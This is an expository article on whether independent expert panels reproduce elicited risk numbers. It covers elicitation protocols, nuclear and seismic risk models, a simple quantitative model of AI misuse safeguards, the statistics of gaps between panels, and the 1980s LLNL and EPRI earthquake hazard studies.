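# Reproducibility of Elicited Risk Parameters Across Independent Expert Panels

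## What elicited risk numbers are and what it means to reproduce them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments of an unknown quantity, usually as a best estimate with an uncertainty range. Risk analysts use it when they lack adequate data for a model input, such as how often a rare pipe rupture happens, how large an earthquake a poorly mapped region can produce, or how many people would try to misuse an AI system. They recruit a panel of experts, combine the panel's judgments into one result, and enter that result into the model, where it looks like any other input. But the result came from particular people, and the analysts could have asked others who were equally qualified. Reproducibility is the extent to which another panel, chosen independently and run in the same way, would have given the same number.

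Reproducibility matters because elicited risk numbers can rarely be checked against outcomes. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that when analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident are negligible evidence that they were right. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, the same clean record would still occur more than 99% of the time. Researchers can, however, test the estimate this year by asking a second panel for its own.

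### How a panel produces a number

In most elicitations, the organizers select experts, brief them, question them, let them discuss their answers, invite them to revise, and combine the final answers. The protocol is the fixed procedure for these stages. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes one established protocol in full. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and the protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions.

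The criteria for choosing experts are loose enough that many different panels could meet them. Seniority, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor predictors of who will judge well, so the main criterion is whether a person can understand the questions, and the organizers then aim for variety. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 participants. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, put the usual practical advice at four to ten, since with fewer than five, one outlier can swing the average, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds very little.

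At the briefing, the organizers explain the purpose and go through the questions. The experts may consult anyone except each other. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first round, because people anchor on figures they have just seen, even irrelevant ones.

Then come the questions. For a quantity, the facilitator asks for four things in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. (For the probability of a one-off event, the facilitator drops the last item.) Since experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst has to put their ranges on a common footing. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the adjusted limits are

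B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

If an expert estimates 20 and is 60% confident in a range of 10 to 40, scaling that range linearly to 80% confidence widens it to about 7 to 47.

The analyst graphs everyone's answers under code names, and the group discusses them. The facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal where people read the question differently, and the experts don't have to reach consensus. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the analyst usually takes the plain average of the low values, the best guesses and the high values separately.

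A worked example in the guide shows how much one participant can change a group's estimate. The group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. Every expert but one gave 0.50 or less, yet the first-round average was 10.16. Without that expert, the average would have been 0.50 or less, at least twenty times lower. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32; the true figure was 0.14. Discussion reduced the error here, but only because the other experts had good reasons to offer.

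IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed at the RAND Corporation. In an early exercise, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the method: anonymous opinions, feedback between rounds in the form of statistical summaries, and a group answer that is itself a statistic. The version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) uses four questionnaires and requires anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. Dalkey found that opinions usually converge strongly from round to round. This reduces the spread within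 one panel, but another panel might converge just as strongly on a different answer.

Other protocols reach the final estimate differently. Under SHELF, a protocol from Sheffield, the experts discuss the question until they agree on a single distribution for the group. Under Cooke's classical model, the experts never see each other's answers, and the analyst applies performance weighting, which weights experts by their scores on test questions with known answers. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare these protocols properly, and of no study that measures how much the facilitator matters. In medicine, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) found in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* that existing guidelines disagree on many points and that almost none of their recommendations rest on empirical evidence.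 Two teams that both follow a published guide may therefore not be using the same protocol, because they can still differ in many ways that nobody has tested.

### Where the numbers go in nuclear and earthquake models

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the frequency and consequences of accidents from the probabilities of component events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it for reactors and explains the method in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and draw an event tree of the ways the plant might respond. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that would disable it. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that lead to the same outcome. If a pipe breaks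 once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in 500 demands, that path contributes two core-damage accidents per million years. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material escapes and whom it harms, with growing uncertainty. Operating records can supply the failure rates of common components, and experts supply much of the rest. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, which describes the method of a large reactor study called NUREG-1150, explains that some accident phenomena are too rare or too severe to resolve by experiment. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) mentions human error and accidents during low-power shutdown among the areas where a recent NRC study relied on elicitation.

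Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often ground shaking at a site will exceed each level. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) divides it into five steps: identify the sources of earthquakes, estimate how often each source produces each magnitude, find the distances to the site, predict the shaking for each magnitude and distance, and combine everything into a yearly rate for each level of shaking. The second step normally uses the Gutenberg-Richter law, log₁₀ λ = a − bm, where λ is the yearly rate of earthquakes above magnitude m, and a and b are constants for the region. Statistics and geology determine a and b where earthquakes are frequent. Where earthquakes are rare, experts have to judge which values, sources and maximum magnitudes to give weight to, and in the United States they do so under the SSHAC guidelines, which the NRC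 published in 1997. Small differences of judgment can matter a good deal. Lowering b from 1 to 0.8, for example, raises the share of earthquakes above magnitude 5 that are also above magnitude 7 from one in a hundred to one in forty.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) team needs to know how many times a backup pump fails to start per 1,000 attempts. The team asks five experts (panel A) and asks them again a year later. It then asks five different experts (panel B), using the same protocol.

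| Who answers | Individual answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2, 3, 4, 6, 35 | 10 | 4 |
| Panel A, a year later | 2, 4, 4, 5, 40 | 11 | 4 |
| Panel B | 3, 4, 5, 8, 40 | 12 | 5 |

Repeatability is agreement when the same panel answers the same questions again. It is good here, since panel A's average is 10 the first time and 11 the second. Reproducibility is agreement between independent panels that follow the same protocol. It is also good, since the other panel's average is 12. Robustness is agreement when the protocol or the method of combining answers changes. It is poor, since panel A's result drops from 10 to 4 when the median replaces the average.

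Suppose the pump then fails 40 times in its first 1,000 starts in service. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and both panels' estimates were too low by a factor of three or more. The panels agreed because their members had read the same manuals and learned from the same kinds of plant, so most of them overlooked the same weakness. One person on each panel came close, but the median would have barely reflected that person's estimate. In the starfish case, the outlier was badly wrong. An analyst cannot tell from the answers alone whether an outlier is closer to the truth than the rest of the panel.

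Rae and colleagues treat agreement between repeated analyses as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, so studies of agreement can refute a claim to accuracy but never confirm one. Disagreement also sets a minimum size for the error. If one panel says 2% and another says 20%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of at least 3.2 (the square root of ten), whatever the true value. Rae and colleagues cite benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants from common data. Differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common, and some reached six. However, the teams chose their own methods, so these differences reflect poor robustness as well as any poor reproducibility, and no one can say how much of the gap would have remained under a common protocol.

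Much of the literature uses different terms. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) uses "reliability" for the extent to which a repeated analysis yields the same results, which covers both repeatability and reproducibility, and contrasts it with "validity". Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, say that the meaning of these terms depends on one's view of probability. If a probability is a fact about the world, two panels with different answers cannot both be right. Bayesians, however, hold that a probability expresses the assessor's own uncertainty, so two panels with different knowledge can give different numbers without either making a mistake. This raises the question of why we should expect reproducibility at all.

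The best answer comes from what regulators want a panel for. In its elicitation guidance, the NRC states that the ultimate objective is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, which makes a panel a sample of that community. If replacing the panel changes the number a lot, the number represents only the panel's members, and a regulator who treats it as the view of the field is mistaken under any interpretation of probability.

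Disagreement within a panel is separate from disagreement between panels. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* reports low to moderate agreement among ten accident investigators at a European airline who rated the same twelve events, which describes within-panel spread. Between-panel spread is how far the combined ratings of those ten would differ from the combined ratings of another ten, and it could be small even if the individuals disagree about every event.

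### A simple safeguard model

The same questions arise for AI. A safeguard model is a quantitative model of how much a given protection on an AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, reduces the risk of serious harm. The simplest useful version has four factors:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguard × chance that it then succeeds × harm per success.

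If there are 50 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard and then a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Without the safeguard, no attempts are stopped, and the expected harm is $100 million a year.

This model resembles two published models but is simpler. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies frequency, probability and harm in the same way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a set level. In its model, attackers differ in how much time they will spend before giving up, so a safeguard that only slows people down also deters some of them. The model also subtracts the harm that people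 could do without the AI system, which leaves the uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance, speed or scale of success from using AI.

| Factor | What someone can measure | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Past attempts, where incident records exist | How many people will try once a capable system is available |
| Chance of getting past the safeguard | How long hired testers need to get round it | How real attackers compare with the testers |
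| Chance of then succeeding | Scores on capability tests; trials of people working with and without AI | Whether success on a test carries over to a real attack |
| Harm per success | Losses from similar past events | Harm from an event without precedent |

The second factor is the nearest to a measurement. Clymer and colleagues propose using a red team, a group with an incentive to defeat the safeguards, and recording how many harmful requests each member gets answered in a given number of hours. This still requires some judgment, for instance about ways of evading an account ban that a tester cannot legally try. The estimate of the number of attempts is the weakest. Murray and colleagues can draw baseline figures for cyberattacks from historical data, but they need expert panels, run under IDEA, to estimate how AI changes them. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold disagreement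 between two panels on the number of attempts produces a tenfold difference in the result, however many hours the red team works.

How finely the model is divided affects its robustness. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, in which case the product of their estimates describes no coherent attack. If a panel estimates the last two probabilities separately, their product may differ from the figure it would give for both together.

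### Measuring how closely two panels agree

Suppose panel A puts the chance of success after getting past the safeguard at 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%, and panel B puts it at 6%, with a range of 3% to 12%. The obvious way to compare them is by the ratio of their central estimates (the medians, if each panel supplies a distribution), which is 3. For small probabilities, a ratio is much more informative than a difference. These estimates are only four percentage points apart, but panel B's implies three times the expected harm.

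Analysts often take the logarithm of the ratio instead. In base 10, a ratio of 3 is a difference of 0.48, and a ratio of 10 is a difference of 1. Logarithms are convenient because the factors of the model multiply, so their log differences add. If panel B also expects twice as many attempts, that adds 0.30, for a total of 0.78, which corresponds to a sixfold difference in expected harm. Differences can also cancel. If panel B had instead expected a third as many attempts, the two panels would have agreed exactly on expected harm while disagreeing threefold on both inputs, so it is useful to compare the inputs as well as the result.

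The ratio between two panels' estimates is misleading when the probabilities are close to 1. If one panel estimates that a safeguard stops 90% of attempts and another estimates 99%, the ratio is only 1.1. But 10% of attempts get past the safeguard under the first estimate and 1% under the second, so the expected harm differs by a factor of ten. The comparison should use the probability that is multiplied to calculate expected harm, which here is the probability that an attempt gets past the safeguard.

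Neither measure accounts for how unsure the panels were, which is why the overlap of their intervals also matters. The ranges above overlap from 3% to 5%, which is about a fifth of their combined span of 1% to 12% on a logarithmic scale. This is weak agreement, and neither panel's best estimate falls inside the other's range. But vague answers increase overlap, and a panel that answers "between 0.01% and 100%" overlaps with every other panel, so the width of the intervals has to be reported alongside the overlap.

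Some panels give categories instead of numbers, such as high or low risk. The usual measure is then kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two panels each sort the same 100 attack scenarios, each calls 80 of them low risk, and they agree on 84. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

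How much agreement is enough depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues cite NUREG-1150, which estimated the yearly chance of an early death near two of the reactors at 5 in 10 million, against a target of 5 in a million. An error of up to tenfold would not have changed the verdict. In the safeguard example, panel A's 2% gives an expected harm of $10 million a year and panel B's 6% gives $30 million. A developer with a limit of $200 million can ignore the difference, but if the limit is $20 million, the system is safe enough to release under panel A's estimate and not under panel B's.

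## How far two panels should differ by chance

Two panels that follow the same protocol perfectly will still give different numbers because they contain different people. To judge whether a threefold gap between panels is a failure of reproducibility, we need to know how large a gap chance differences in membership would produce. The standard way to estimate this is to treat each panel as a random sample of the experts the organizers could have recruited.

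### A panel as a sample of experts

Suppose each expert estimates a small probability, and the analyst takes base-10 logarithms and averages them. (This gives the logarithm of the geometric mean.) Then

variance of a panel's result = τ² + σ²/n,

where n is the number of experts, σ is the standard deviation of the experts' answers around their own panel's center, and τ is the standard deviation of anything that moves a whole panel's answers up or down together. The gap between two independent panels has twice this variance.

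The simplest case has nine experts per panel and no panel-level term (τ = 0). With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the experts are within a factor of ten of the center. Each panel's result then has a standard deviation of 1/√9 = 0.33, and the gap between two panels has a standard deviation of 0.33 × √2 = 0.47. If the logarithms are normally distributed, half of all pairs of panels will be within 0.67 × 0.47 = 0.32 of each other, a factor of about 2, and 95% will be within 1.96 × 0.47 = 0.92, a factor of about 8. A threefold gap, like the earlier one between 2% and 6%, would occur in nearly a third of pairs. If the experts disagreed half as much (σ = 0.5), the 95% limit would be a factor of 2.9, so a threefold gap would occur in fewer than 5% of pairs.

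Now let τ be 0.3, so a typical panel as a whole is off by a factor of two. The standard deviation of a panel's result rises to √(0.09 + 0.11) = 0.45. The typical gap becomes a factor of about 2.7, and the 95% limit becomes a factor of about 17.

| Experts per panel | Typical gap, τ = 0 | 95% limit, τ = 0 | Typical gap, τ = 0.3 | 95% limit, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 24 | 3.6 | 41 |
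| 9 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 | 17 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Adding experts shrinks σ²/n toward zero but does not reduce the panel-level term, so the 95% limit on the difference between two panels never falls below 6.8. With more than eleven experts per panel, the panel-level term is larger than σ²/n. Organizers seldom do this calculation. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitations for clinical trials, reports that most studies gave little or no reason for the size of their panels. One exception proposed using the central limit theorem to choose the number of experts, but that theorem covers only σ²/n and not the panel-level term.

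Referees' grades for telescope proposals are a real example of the expert term. At the European Southern Observatory, referees grade proposals alone before they meet. *Peer-review under review* (2018) reports that the top quarters chosen by two independent referees overlapped by 34% on average, where chance would give 25%. For panels of six, the overlap was 55%. Averaging alone would produce roughly this improvement. If two referees' grades correlate at 0.2, which gives an overlap of 34%, the average grades of two panels of six should correlate at 0.6, which gives about 54%. Discussion could not have shifted any panel as a whole, because the referees had not yet talked to each other.

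### What moves a whole panel

Several things can shift a whole panel's estimates in the same direction. One facilitator may press harder than another for reasons a number could be high. One briefing may open with an alarming case. The organizers may recruit through their own contacts and end up with seven of the nine members from the same school of thought. Averaging the nine estimates doesn't remove a bias the members share, and adding a tenth member wouldn't either, because the same bias would affect that person too.

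Even a weak correlation between errors within each panel can widen the gap between panels. In the example, τ = 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08 between the errors of any two members of the same panel, which is too small to notice in the answers. Real correlations may well be higher. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reanalyzes an elicitation with seven engineering consultants, two utility engineers and two academics, and argues that independence is not plausible because the experts had discussed the technical questions beforehand. It also groups the experts by profession because people with similar backgrounds tend to give similar answers. A second panel of seven academics and two consultants might have had a different center. An error that the whole field shares, as in the backup pump example, moves both panels equally and causes no gap.

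Discussion is the hardest source to deal with because it can make a panel look more reproducible than it is. Suppose nine experts with σ = 1 compare answers, and each then moves halfway to the group average. The average doesn't change, so the 95% limit between two such panels is still about 8. But the within-panel spread has halved, so an analyst who calculates σ²/n from the final answers will get a limit of 2.9. Now suppose each expert moves halfway towards one persuasive member instead. This also halves the spread, so the analyst still gets 2.9, but the true limit is about 40 because that member's original answer carries more than half the weight in the average. The true limit would be 24 even with an unlimited number of experts.

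The evidence that this happens comes mostly from grant review. Pier, Carnes and their co-workers gave the same applications to four mock panels modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and read on the same scale. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels, whose members had come to agree with each other, but −0.05 between panels, which is no better than chance. Alpha is also low when the applications are of similar quality, so the figure between panels does not prove that discussion caused the panels to disagree.

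Other studies have found the same pattern, however. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* cites three controlled experiments on grant proposals in which panels agreed less after discussion than individuals had before it, and a study of hospital quality reviews that reached a similar conclusion. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, two panels started from the same scores and comments on four proposals, characterized their strengths and weaknesses differently, and made different scoring decisions on all four. (One panel included community members and the other did not, so this was not a strict replication.)

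The reason discussion would do this is less clear. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, suggest that each panel settles on its own scoring convention by talking about what scores mean, as when one reviewer tells another that their comments are harsher than their score. A risk panel could likewise settle on its own meaning for a phrase such as "serious attempt". The first speaker might also have too much influence, but the best test so far found no sign of it. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, took 1,544 borderline papers at a machine learning conference and randomly chose whether to ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. The choice made no detectable difference to the decisions. Those reviewers typed their comments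 and did not know each other's names, so the result may not carry over to a meeting room.

*Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* cites research in which exchanging reasons usually improved both the reliability and the accuracy of expert judgments. This is compatible with the grant experiments, because discussion should bring separate panels closer together if it spreads evidence available to any panel, and move them apart if it spreads conventions or one member's confidence. Risk questions, unlike grant scores, usually have a true answer that evidence can point to, so the grant experiments probably understate how well risk panels would agree. They do show that narrowing within a panel, which Dalkey observed in Delphi groups, is not evidence of agreement between panels.

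### Multiplying several parameters

The simple safeguard model multiplies four factors. Suppose two panels of nine each estimate all four, with σ = 1, no panel-level term, and errors that are independent across factors. The variances of the four log gaps add, so the standard deviation of the log gap in expected harm is twice that for a single factor. The typical gap rises from about twofold to about fourfold, and the 95% limit from about 8-fold to about 70-fold. With a panel-level term of τ = 0.3 for each factor, the 95% limit is about 300-fold.

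The limit is much higher when errors are correlated. If the gaps on any two factors have a correlation of 0.5, still with no panel-level term, the limit rises from 70 to over 800. If the gaps are perfectly correlated, it rises to about 5,000.

Some correlation is likely, because some people are consistently low or high. Heuff, in *When are there too many experts?*, analyzed 43 experts who had answered 15 questions with known answers for the Dutch public health institute. Heuff called a person an underestimator if the truth fell above their range on at least three more questions than it fell below, and found many more underestimators than overestimators. A panel that happened to recruit several underestimators would be low on every factor. The correlation can also be negative, which reduces the expected difference between panels. For example, someone who expects many attempts may picture mostly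 amateurs, and so give each attempt a lower chance of success.

These figures assume that every factor is small enough to vary freely. A probability near 1 cannot be ten times higher, so the figures overstate the upper end of the range for such factors. If both panels take one of the four factors from the same red-team result, the limit with independent errors also drops from 70 to 40.

### Why means reproduce worse than medians

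So far the panel's result has been an average of logarithms, but many analysts average the probabilities themselves. Suppose eight experts say 1 in 100,000 and one says 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the one high estimate. If that expert is replaced by someone who also says 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean falls about 110-fold, the geometric mean falls by a factor of 2.2, and the median doesn't change.

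Such replacements would be common. If one in nine qualified experts holds the high view, a random panel of nine has a 35% chance of including none of them. In about 45% of pairs, one panel will include at least one and the other will include none, so the two means will differ at least 110-fold. The median changes only if at least five of the nine hold the high view, which would happen in about one panel in 700.

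The median's advantage is smaller when opinions are spread smoothly, and the average of the logarithms is then a better choice. With σ = 1 and nine experts, the standard deviation between panels, on the log scale, is 0.33 for that average and 0.41 for the median. The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the largest answer, which has a standard deviation of about 0.60. This problem also affected two 1980s studies of earthquake hazard at US reactors, by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose means were much further apart than their medians.

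There is still a serious argument for the mean. If a decision-maker thinks each of the nine experts is equally likely to be right, the expected probability of the accident is about 1 in 900, and expected harm should be calculated from that. A regulator who chooses the median gets a steadier number but discards the ninth expert's information about the worst case, so it would be better to publish both the mean and the median.

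A panel's median also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged probability distributions was close to 200. An earlier version of the paper, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), has a simpler example, in which two experts have equally wide lognormal distributions with medians of 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, and the median of the combined distribution is 3.

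Over 570 predictions, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as the errors from combining the distributions first. This result concerns accuracy, which researchers usually measure when they compare ways of combining answers. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of a large set of rules in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* and found that most scored very similarly. When rules are similarly accurate, an analyst can choose the one whose results reproduce best.

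### How little two panels reveal

The most direct way to measure between-panel spread is to run a second panel. The estimated standard deviation is then the log gap between the two results divided by √2. For results of 2% and 6%, it is 0.48/√2 = 0.34. This estimate includes both the panel-level and expert terms of the formula.

The estimate is also extremely uncertain. For k panels, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from √((k − 1)/χ²_high) to √((k − 1)/χ²_low) times the estimate, where χ²_low and χ²_high cut off the bottom and top 2.5% of a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For an estimate of 0.34, the last column below converts this interval into a range for the gap that 95% of future pairs of panels would stay within.

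| Panels | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate | 95% limit on the gap, if the estimate is 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 2.6 to no meaningful limit |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 3.6 to about 490 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 4.4 to about 50 |

With two panels, the upper end of the interval corresponds to gaps of about thirty orders of magnitude. Gaps that large are not believable, but two panels don't provide enough data to rule them out. A second panel that comes close to the first is therefore also weak reassurance. With nine experts per panel, σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, more than a third of pairs of panels agree within a factor of 2, even though one pair in twenty differs by more than a factor of 17.

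Separating the two terms is harder still. In the example, the standard deviation of a panel's result is 0.33 without the panel-level term and 0.45 with it. If ten panels gave an estimate of exactly 0.45, the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.82. Because that range includes 0.33, the organizers could not tell whether there was any panel-level effect.

Asking more questions is an easier way to learn how much panels differ than adding panels. If two panels answer 20 questions and the gaps are independent, the interval for a common standard deviation runs from 0.76 to 1.4 times the estimate, which is narrower than with ten panels and one question. But a facilitator who pushes answers upward will affect all 20 questions, so the gaps won't be fully independent and the real interval will be wider.

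### What one panel can reveal about itself

Most organizers have only one panel and no money for another, but they can still resample it by recalculating the result from different subsets of its members.

The simplest method is to leave out one expert at a time, which shows whether the result depends on a single person. In the example with eight low answers and one high one, eight of the nine omissions change the mean only slightly, and the ninth cuts it 110-fold. But the leave-one-out averages vary much less than the averages of separate panels, because any two of the subsets differ by only one member. With nine experts and σ = 1, the leave-one-out averages have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the analyst has to multiply by (n − 1)/√n, or 2.7, to get the correct 0.33. Statisticians call this correction the jackknife. It works for averages but is unreliable for medians.

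de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke’s Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, left out each expert in turn in 49 studies with between 4 and 48 experts. The scores varied less in larger studies. Under the performance-weighted rules they became stable from 21 experts, and under equal weights only from 32. However, de Nooy tracked the combined result's calibration score, which measures how well its ranges fit the test questions, and a calibration score can stay the same while the estimate the risk model needs moves a good deal. Performance weighting has a further complication. Course material from TU Delft's *Expert selection* notes that removing one expert can change the information scores of those who remain. This happens because the analyst judges how narrow each person's ranges are against a scale that stretches from the lowest answer to the highest.

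The bootstrap avoids the small-change problem. The analyst draws nine experts at random from the nine on the panel, allowing repeats, so some experts may be left out. Thousands of such draws give a distribution of results whose spread approximates σ/√n, though it is about 6% too low for a panel of nine. In the example, 35% of the draws omit the expert who said 1 in 100, which makes the instability of the mean obvious. But the bootstrap can't recover a view that nobody on the panel holds. If that expert had never been recruited, all nine answers would be identical and every draw would give 1 in 100,000.

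The closest thing to a second panel is a split-half comparison, in which the analyst randomly divides the experts into two equal groups and compares their results. Because each group is half the size of the full panel, the log gap between them is √2 times the gap between two full panels, so the analyst divides it by √2. Heuff drew 100 random panels of each of several sizes from the pool of 43 and found that the performance of small panels depended on who was drawn, while larger panels were more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Part of that stability comes from overlap between the larger panels. Two panels of 25 from a pool of 43 must share at least 7 members and will share between 14 and 15 on average, whereas independent panels needn't share any.

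All of these methods estimate σ²/n, but none can estimate τ², because every subset had the same facilitator, read the same briefing and took part in the same discussion. Organizers should at least resample the private first-round answers as well as the final ones, since discussion will have drawn the final ones together. *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021) illustrates the wider limitation. Twenty experts scored ways of generating electricity, and the average usually settled after about five scores. The authors inferred that adding people from the same pool would hardly change it, but accepted that another group of experts might produce quite different scores.

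### Are differences between experts just noise?

The formula treats experts as interchangeable draws. If some are persistently better than others, a panel's quality depends on whom the organizers recruited, and performance weighting can improve its estimates, but if the differences in their scores are due to luck, weighting only adds noise.

Cooke and colleagues call the second possibility the random expert hypothesis. They tested it on 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 526 experts. Each expert had given a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of a set of test questions. For every question, the researchers shuffled the answers among the panel's members, so a scrambled expert might have Smith's answer to the first question, Jones's to the second and Smith's again to the third. They did this 1,000 times for each study and scored the scrambled experts the same way as the real ones.

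The random expert hypothesis holds that differences between experts' scores are due to chance, in which case shuffling the answers among the experts should not change the pattern of scores. But if some experts are consistently overconfident, shuffling spreads their mistakes across the whole panel, and neither the good experts nor the bad ones stand out. Under the hypothesis, the real panel's average accuracy score would be expected to beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 2.45 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which had a probability of less than one in ten trillion by chance. The researchers used eight measures, including the best score, the worst score and the spread of scores, and the hypothesis failed on all of them. They estimate that it might still hold in about a fifth of the studies.

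In *Is every expert equal?*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, Harkema (2022) repeated the test on 50 studies, comparing only the best expert in each real panel with the best in each scrambled one. The real panel's best expert beat the median best expert from the scrambled panels in 38 of the 50 studies, which again rules out pure chance. Harkema then divided the studies by field.

| Field | Studies | Real best expert above the scrambled median | p, from counting successes | p, from summing percentiles |
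|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 15 | 11 (73%) | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| Policy | 14 | 9 (64%) | 0.21 | 0.069 |
| Science | 21 | 18 (86%) | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |

Harkema used a two-sided test at the 5% level, which required p below 0.025, and could not reject randomness for health or policy. This is weak evidence that experts in those fields are interchangeable. The success rate in health was 73%, close to the 76% for all the studies together, and with only 15 studies, the counting test would reject randomness only about half the time even if the true rate were 76%. Cooke and colleagues used a one-sided test, under which the second p-value for health would have counted as a rejection.

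If experts differ persistently, performance weighting can improve accuracy, but it may make panels less reproducible. With unequal weights, the expert term becomes σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and the panel behaves like a smaller one. Cooke and colleagues give an example from a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions. When they calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, only 8 experts received weight in any set, and for 7 of those the weight ranged from 0 to 1. A panel that gives one expert all the weight is effectively a panel of one. With σ = 1, the 95% limit between two such panels is a factor of about 590, compared with about 8 for panels of nine equally weighted experts. The true figure would be lower if the top scorers on different panels agree more closely than experts in general, but scores on one panel's test questions cannot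 establish that.

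## Two rival studies of earthquake hazard at the same American reactors

In the 1980s, two organizations used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. They ranked the plants in much the same order, but their mean estimates for several plants differed by a factor of 100 or more. The NRC, which had to decide whether the plants were safe enough, had two estimates for each site, both from qualified earth scientists.

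In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to consider whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The NRC was already paying LLNL, a government laboratory in California, to develop methods of hazard analysis, and in response it asked LLNL for estimates at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), explains that the NRC also recommended an independent study by the industry, partly for comparison with LLNL's. A consortium of utilities paid EPRI, the industry's research institute, which produced estimates for 56 of the same sites.

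The NRC had therefore asked for something close to a second panel, but not for the same protocol, and EPRI developed its own.

### How the two studies used their experts

LLNL's eleven seismicity experts each drew a map dividing the region into zones. For every zone, they gave the constants a and b of the Gutenberg-Richter law and the largest earthquake they thought possible. Its five ground-motion experts each supplied several models of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake.

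The experts filled in questionnaires on their own. Bernreuter, Savy and colleagues (1984), in *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, describe feedback meetings for refining the answers. LLNL did not seek agreement among the experts. It calculated the hazard separately for each of the 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert, drawing inputs at random from the experts' stated ranges, and combined the results into one distribution for each site.

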